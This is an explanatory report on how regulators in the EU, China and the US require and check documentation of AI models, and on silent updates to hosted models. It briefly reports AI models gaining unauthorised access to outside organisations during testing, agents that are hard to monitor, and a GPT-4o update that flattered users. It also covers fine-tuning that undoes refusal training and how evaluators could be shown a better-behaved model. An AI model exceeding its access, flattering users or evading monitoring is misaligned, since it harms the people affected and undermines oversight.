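AI in a regulated product goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which sometimes lets the manufacturer do the assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for high-risk AI.

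Notified bodies can examine the documentation and the training and test data, and run their own tests if they find the provider's unconvincing. They can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if other reasonable means of checking have failed. National authorities that supervise systems already on the market face a similar restriction on access to source code. So even outside checks under the Act normally rely on documents, with access to the system itself as a last resort.

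A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list. The Act allows this if, for example, the system only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment, but not if it profiles people. The benefits office's declaration said that its assistant helped caseworkers prepare decisions, so an office in the EU might try to use this exemption. It would have to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry, so outsiders can no longer read them there, but authorities can still request the full assessment.

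The completeness problem also arises here, because the EU has no Annex IV file for a system whose provider wrongly decided that it did not need one.

### Later deadlines, and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act therefore does not yet require any provider to keep an Annex IV file.

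Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its provider makes "significant changes" to its design after that. Providers can keep selling further copies of the same model and type without new certification as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits assistant, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

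The exception is understandable for a machine that doesn't change after it leaves the factory. For software, it gives providers a reason to release early and then to describe each update as insignificant.

### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it current, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by August 2025.

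Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must state the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it can go into, its release date, its architecture and its number of parameters. The provider must also describe the training process and the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used for training, and the energy consumed.

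The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The documentation must then also cover evaluations, adversarial testing and, where applicable, the system architecture, including how the software components feed into each other. For smaller models, Annex XI mostly covers only the model layer.

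Companies that build on a model need some of this information too. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, they receive the architecture, the number of parameters and the versions of relevant software. The European Commission's *Recital 101* says they need a good understanding of a model to integrate it and meet their own legal obligations. A hiring-software company could hardly complete its Annex IV file without this information.

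### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns Annex XI into a form. The form shows who may receive each entry: the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories complete it by the time they release a model. They update it when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep the old editions for ten years. An inspector could therefore check what a company said about its model at an earlier date.

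The form is short and suggests a general description of the architecture in about 20 words, which could begin with "a transformer with a mixture of experts". It allows considerably more space for the training process. The AI Office receives the parameter count to at least two significant figures, while companies that build on the model get a range.

One entry in the form is for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. For a downloadable model, this could be a hash, which would let anyone confirm that they have the declared weights. For a model run on the company's own servers, the suggested evidence is the web address through which customers reach it. This is much weaker evidence, since the company can put a different model behind the same address.

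Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in another way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

### The Model Report

The Code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to send the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time they put the model on the market. It comes closer to a design declaration than anything in Annex IV or Annex XI, because signatories must send the report without waiting for a request. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first.

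The report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and behavioural tendencies, how the company developed it, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also covers how people use the model or are likely to use it, including any use within the company to develop other models. The company must explain how it wants the model to behave and which topics the model should refuse, and must provide the system prompt.

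A report must also describe the versions on offer, including how their safeguards differ. It would therefore have to distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2, although they share an underlying model.

The rest of the report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It includes the evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because it cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help, and the AI Office could watch for evidence that it can.

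A signatory to the Code must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. If the company is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It then has five working days to give the AI Office access to the updated report, along with a log of what changed and why.

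For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if, among other things, the model has not changed.

These triggers cover most of the system layer, which is an improvement on counting new model versions. However, the company decides whether a change is material, and the test concerns only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The website version of Grok 4 became much more willing to validate pseudo-science within two weeks, but that change would probably not have required a new report. The AI Office also cannot easily notice an update that a company wrongly decided not to report.

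### Which changes to a high-risk system count

For high-risk systems, by contrast, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

Changes planned in advance are therefore exempt. For systems that continue learning after release, the Act states this exemption separately and ties it to the Annex IV entry on planned changes. The FDA's change plans follow the same idea, but the FDA must authorise a plan first. In the EU, a provider that assesses itself can write its own plan, judge it adequate and later rely on it, all without outside approval. A vague plan would benefit the provider because it would exempt more changes.

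Suppose the benefits office is in the EU, the rules are in force and its assistant is high-risk. In the spring, the office moves to a new model snapshot. It had not planned for this change, so it matters whether the new weights affect compliance, for example with the accuracy requirements. The office can only find out by testing. If the assistant still complies, the office records the change in its file and keeps using the assistant.

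The payment tool the office adds in the summer is easier to judge. It very likely counts as a substantial modification, even though the model is the same, because the office designed its human oversight around caseworkers who make every decision, and the assistant can now send money without a caseworker.

The fraud team's use in the autumn is harder to classify. The team wants the assistant to pick out suspicious claimants, which is a new purpose, but the definition of substantial modification requires a change to the system, and nobody has changed it. The Act also defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its documents, which the office has not revised. The wording therefore leaves room to argue that the team is misusing the old system without modifying it, although it would be odd if the office could avoid a new assessment by neglecting to update its documents.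 The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the question.

### When somebody else changes the purpose

Article 25 covers changes made by another organisation. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same happens if a deployer changes the purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk when it was not before. For example, an employer that bought a general writing assistant and used it to rank job applicants would have to produce the Annex IV file itself.

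The employer would need help, since it did not build the assistant. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Union requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider will probably put that in its standard terms. The employer would then have to document a design it knows little about.

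### Companies that modify a general-purpose model

Many companies *fine-tune* a general-purpose model, which means training it further on their own data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models help companies work out whether they are the provider. As an indicative threshold, the guidelines count a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the further training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

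A standard approximation for the training computation of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of *tokens*, or fragments of words, in the training data. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Its training took about

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

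so the threshold for a modifier is $2 \times 10^{24}$. A group of hospitals that fine-tunes the whole model on 5 billion tokens of medical text uses $3 \times 10^{21}$, less than a six-hundredth of the threshold. To exceed it, the hospitals would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens.

If the hospitals could not find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for one with systemic risk. Their own compute would still be well below either threshold.

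A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data. When the original provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the provider updates the existing documentation.

The threshold spares thousands of small companies from writing documentation about models they barely changed. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the computation set by the threshold. The measure also leaves out changes to the system layer, such as adding tools or rewriting a system prompt, because they involve no training. If the hospitals' product is high-risk, Annex IV would partly make up for this by requiring them to describe the fine-tuning and the tools.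 Otherwise, they may have no duty to document either.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

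Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Neither ground clearly covers a routine check of a model against its documents, like the IAEA's repeat visits to a plant that has caused no concern, although the second ground is broad.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the provider to learn which tests they use and prepare its model for them, though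 the provider's own staff would presumably be the ones switching the logging off.

Access to the hosting infrastructure is especially useful for checking a declaration. With only the ordinary API, evaluators can test how a model behaves but cannot see which weights produced its answers. With access to the servers, they could check the weights and the system prompt directly.

The implementing regulation also requires the Commission, when judging an expert's independence, to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

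The AI Office can also inspect premises for the finished systems it supervises, which are most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter the company's offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and the engineers and servers they most want to see may be elsewhere if the developer is American. Until December 2027, they also have no Annex IV file to compare with what they find.

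The fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq reports that Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3% maximum to ignoring a request or refusing access, not the 1% given in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had used them that week in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of these models, dates the requests to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Virkkunen's interview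 had already been published by then.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright. It wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal enquiries.

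The Commission also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they protected their models from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The requests came shortly after a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports.

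The Commission did not name the companies at first. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

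Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told ECO that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

### Documents and running models

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, or any comparison of a company's documentation with the model the company was running. The questions made public so far concern safety practices, incidents and copyright, and none requires a company to show that its customers get the model described in its documents. Outside researchers cannot check this themselves, because they cannot reliably link a published evaluation to the model a company is serving.

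Three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computation a company used and how its model scored in evaluations. They also called on the Commission to use its powers beyond information requests, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

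The criticism is fair, although four months is a short time for a full evaluation. The Commission has the legal access it would need and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Staffing may limit it more. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. That is slightly fewer people than the FAA had in the single office that oversaw Boeing.

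## Filing before release in China and the United States

Chinese officials review documents and also test some AI models before the public can use them. They focus on what a model will say much more than on how it works. In the United States, three states have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety information when they release a powerful model. The federal government reviews a model before release only if the developer volunteers it.

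### China's algorithm registry

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts, videos or products people see online, came into force in March 2022. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The main duty is in Article 24, which Bit Wise quotes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company must report its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and submit a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public.

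The company has ten working days from launch to file, so the filing can come after release. If the filed information changes, Article 24 of the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (China Law Translate, 2022) allows another ten working days to update it.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the filing form, based on screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name every dataset it used to train the model and give the source. It must also say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual mentions pages on the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks but doesn't show them. Sheehan and Du conclude that the registry apparently does not give the government the underlying code, though some observers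 had assumed it did.

The CAC publishes much less than it collects. The first thirty public filings, released in August 2022, usually had one page each, with six short answers. The social network Weibo described its list of hot searches roughly like this:

$$\text{ranking score} = (\text{searches} + \text{discussion} + \text{dissemination}) \times \text{interaction rate}$$

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this answer. It would also stay true if Weibo changed how it measured any of the four quantities, so a duty to report changes achieves little when the original answer is so general. The confidential answers may be more specific.

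It is also unclear how much officials can do with the confidential answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report that employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the CAC. But they think the registry was a sensible start, because it showed officials which algorithms were influential and where they needed to ask for more information.

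### The second filing, for generative AI

The CAC soon asked for more. China extended the registry to software that generates synthetic media in late 2022, and to generative AI services in general in 2023. On paper, the 2023 rules add little. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment, and to file, update and cancel their entries under the 2022 rules, so the ten-day deadline for changes still applies.

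In practice, the CAC set up a second and much harder filing for generative models that the public can use. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the process together from Chinese documents and from interviews with lawyers in 2024. A company usually completes the ordinary registration first, which is largely a formality. It then submits:

- a security self-assessment;
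- the service agreement for users;
- the rules its staff followed when labelling data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- the questions it used to test the model.

The keyword list covers part of the system layer.

The company also creates test accounts for the CAC's provincial office to try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC outsources the testing to other agencies. If the testers don't like the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what they ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected the main concern to be politically sensitive and other banned content. The 2023 rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values".

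Scholars disagree about whether China's filing requirement amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public-facing generative models, Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan. A company cannot formally fail, but it can be stuck in testing for a long time while its product stays offline.

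The CAC reported that 190 models had completed the filing by August 2024, but it does not publish the number still waiting. In May 2024, the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models, about 45% of them registered, but research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

The tests let Chinese officials see for themselves how the model behaves, which documents cannot do. But the officials use accounts that the company set up for them. A dishonest company could give those accounts a better-behaved version of the model, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Officials do seem to stay in touch with companies after launch, which would make this riskier for the company.

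The process may also be too slow for the number of models. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up and was considering full testing only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost to companies.

### The federal reporting rule and its revocation

The United States briefly had a compulsory federal reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company that was training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training activities, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model had done in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing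 power.

The order did not require companies to describe a model's architecture. But they had to report models they were still planning, just as states must report planned nuclear facilities under modified Code 3.1, so officials could learn of a model before its launch. The reports on clusters would also have helped officials check that declarations were complete, because a large cluster with no declared training run would have given them reason to ask how it was being used.

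In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What the states ask for

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same class of models, and they kept the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. It includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer spends $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a model and later another $3 \times 10^{25}$ on improving it, the total is

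$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

and the improved model falls under the laws. A developer therefore can't escape by training in instalments.

The three laws share most of their wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight.

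None of the laws requires a description of the architecture. A compliant report could omit the network structure, the number of parameters, the training data, the system prompt and the tools. The laws require far fewer items than EU law does for the technical documentation of general-purpose models.

The large developers must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. It explains how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The same framework can cover every model the company makes.

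The differences are mostly in who else gets involved:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
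| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the large developers also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are among the few documents that go to officials but not to the public. Unlike a transparency report, they can cover a model that the company has not released.

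### New York's registration deadline

Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a current *disclosure statement* on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The state has opened an online portal for filing, and The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by that date.

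Under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), a company can't operate without filing a statement, and it risks a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file. The statement covers the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three people for officials to contact. The company must renew the statement when this information changes, but not when it replaces the models it runs.

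The new office that runs New York's scheme can decide what else goes into the statement, and can consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so it could probably add questions about design without a new law. It will also review companies' safety frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. California's law does not assign anyone to review the frameworks or evaluate the systems.

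### When a model is substantially modified

In all three states, a developer must publish a new transparency report by the time it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. None of the laws defines the term. Instead, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

The company must then follow its own test, because it can be penalized for breaking its framework. But unlike a manufacturer with an FDA change plan, it can choose a lenient test without anyone's approval. If it later wants a more lenient one, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", another term that California's law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish a test.

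The wording also refers to versions of the *model*, so a developer that gives an existing model new tools or removes an output filter could argue that the model is unchanged. A careful framework would cover such changes, but a company that wanted to release updates quickly would have a reason to leave them out.

These laws mostly do not cover customers who build on a model. The benefits office did not train a frontier model, so it would not have to publish anything when it gave its assistant the power to make payments. The supplier would not have to either, because it had changed nothing.

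### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going a significant step further than the California and New York laws. Every large developer will have to hire an independent auditor each year. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

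Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require auditors to read this material on the premises and can restrict note-taking, which resembles the arrangement for sensitive drawings of nuclear plants.

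The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

The audit covers compliance with the framework and transparency report requirements, which are in the same section of the law as a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A careful auditor will therefore have to check some claims against the evidence. For example, if a developer says that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and found little risk, the auditor can ask for the test records. But the auditor has no declared architecture to compare with the running system, and the job does not explicitly include confirming that customers get the model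 the company tested.

State officials will also see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report, and even if they ask for access, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer chooses the auditor and can presumably choose another one next year, which gives auditors some reason to be lenient.

### Federal review before release

In late 2026, US federal review of AI models before release is voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

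President Trump added another process by executive order on 2 June 2026, under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. The order followed Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An earlier version allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it over concerns that it would hold back American companies, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

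The review is for "covered frontier models", which are identified by a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency sets the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A developer can work with the government to find out whether its model qualifies, then choose whether to hand it over, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

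*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials completed the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favoured big companies, because they had read the framework and most open-source developers had not. The public also cannot tell whether developers have to describe a model's design when they submit the model.

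On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and review by their boards. The president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If they keep to this, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires it, but will face no legal penalty for ignoring what the auditors find.

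Before the June order, Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is right if the purpose is to stop a dangerous release, because the government cannot use the review to block one. But the review can still help with defence. If officials learn a month early that a model can break into common software, they can help banks and hospitals fix the flaws before attackers get the model.

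Submission is voluntary, but refusing may be difficult. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute with the company, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* questions how voluntary companies' cooperation is when the government has shown that it will apply pressure. Pressure might get more models reviewed, but companies would find it hard to challenge the result or predict what they had to submit.

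OpenAI wants compulsory testing by CAISI before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI has a commercial motive as well as a real concern about safety, since a large company can afford such reviews more easily than its smaller competitors.

### Whether anyone checks the filings

Critics say filing rules produce documents that nobody checks, and much of the evidence supports this. China's ordinary algorithm registration is mostly a formality, and its public entries are too general to be wrong. California requires its emergency services office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but assigns no agency to check whether transparency reports are true.

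Supporters reply that a filing has value even if no one reviews it at the time, because a company that lies in it can be punished later. All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and ban large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. In California, a false statement can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

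A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's sales even for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, far below the 3% that the EU can impose. The penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about risk covers smaller frontier developers too. A company also has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. A lawsuit might still hurt a company's reputation far more than the fine would. But Volkswagen filed false applications despite risking much heavier penalties, presumably because it did not expect to be caught.

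Somebody therefore has to discover the lie, and employees are well placed to do it. Suppose a company says in its published framework that it tests every new version for hacking ability, and an engineer knows that it skipped the last two. Because the commitment is public, the engineer only needs to show that the company broke it, rather than persuade officials that skipping the tests was dangerous. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered" employee who has reasonable cause to report a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. California has similar protections. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

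The Illinois protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who maintains the router or writes system prompts may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The supporters' reply is fairly convincing for risk assessments and safety procedures, especially once Illinois auditors can compare the company's claims with its records. It is much less convincing for the architecture, because a company that never had to describe its architecture can't be caught lying about it. If a developer moved its customers to different weights without telling them, an employee could reveal the change but might struggle to show that it made any statement in the transparency report false.

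## Hosted models that change after release

Most customers use powerful models through an API, or programming interface, which sends their requests to servers run by the developer or a hosting company. They don't have a copy of the weights, so the company can replace the weights or rewrite the system prompt without their noticing. Anyone who relies on published safety results therefore needs a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from the system the developer tested to the system now answering requests.

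### What providers disclose

In a paper on silent updates published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a link at nine developers that sell access to their own models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, including whether a customer can request a version that will not change, whether release notes describe changes in behaviour, and how much notice customers get before a model is withdrawn. They also put four more questions to seven hosts, companies such as Amazon and Replicate that run other developers' models.

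The developers scored 44.4% of the available points on average. Cohere and OpenAI did best, with about 62% each, and Meta did worst, with 22%. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always means one fixed snapshot | 5 |
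| Publishes which snapshot each general name currently means | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but the results are hard to match to a running model. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the scores.

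Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and that snapshot has a fixed name in the API. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers also cannot confirm that a request to the fixed name reaches the evaluated weights, system prompt and filters. The API's reply includes a model name, but Anthropic's own software supplies it, so it isn't independent evidence.

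Chatbot users have even less information. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The average also depends on how many points each question is worth. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a single documented one would refute it. That zero covers only what outsiders can check, so a company may still keep excellent internal records.

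### Names that outlast the model

DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over nineteen months, that name covered ten releases that DeepSeek documented in its release notes. Many customers probably liked getting a better model without changing their code.

The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI says it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact numerical format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses for the same model. A useful declaration therefore has to name the host and the format as well as the model.

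Abraham and Bucknall consider Replicate's system better. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results and request the same version a year later. If a commercial host can do this, fixed versions are practical, and developers that don't offer them are choosing not to.

Abraham and Bucknall go further and say that the evaluator can verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one. That holds only if the host is honest, because computing a hash requires the file, and a remote customer receives only the model's answers and a hash reported by the host. A dishonest host could report the old hash while running weights that are cheaper to serve. Ruling that out would require hardware attestation or recomputing a sample of the work.

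A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so it would not change if the host put a new filter in front of the model or routed some requests elsewhere. And it doesn't show how much a change matters, because fixing a typo in the packaged code produces a completely new hash, just as retraining the model does.

### Changes that users noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which it thinks weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

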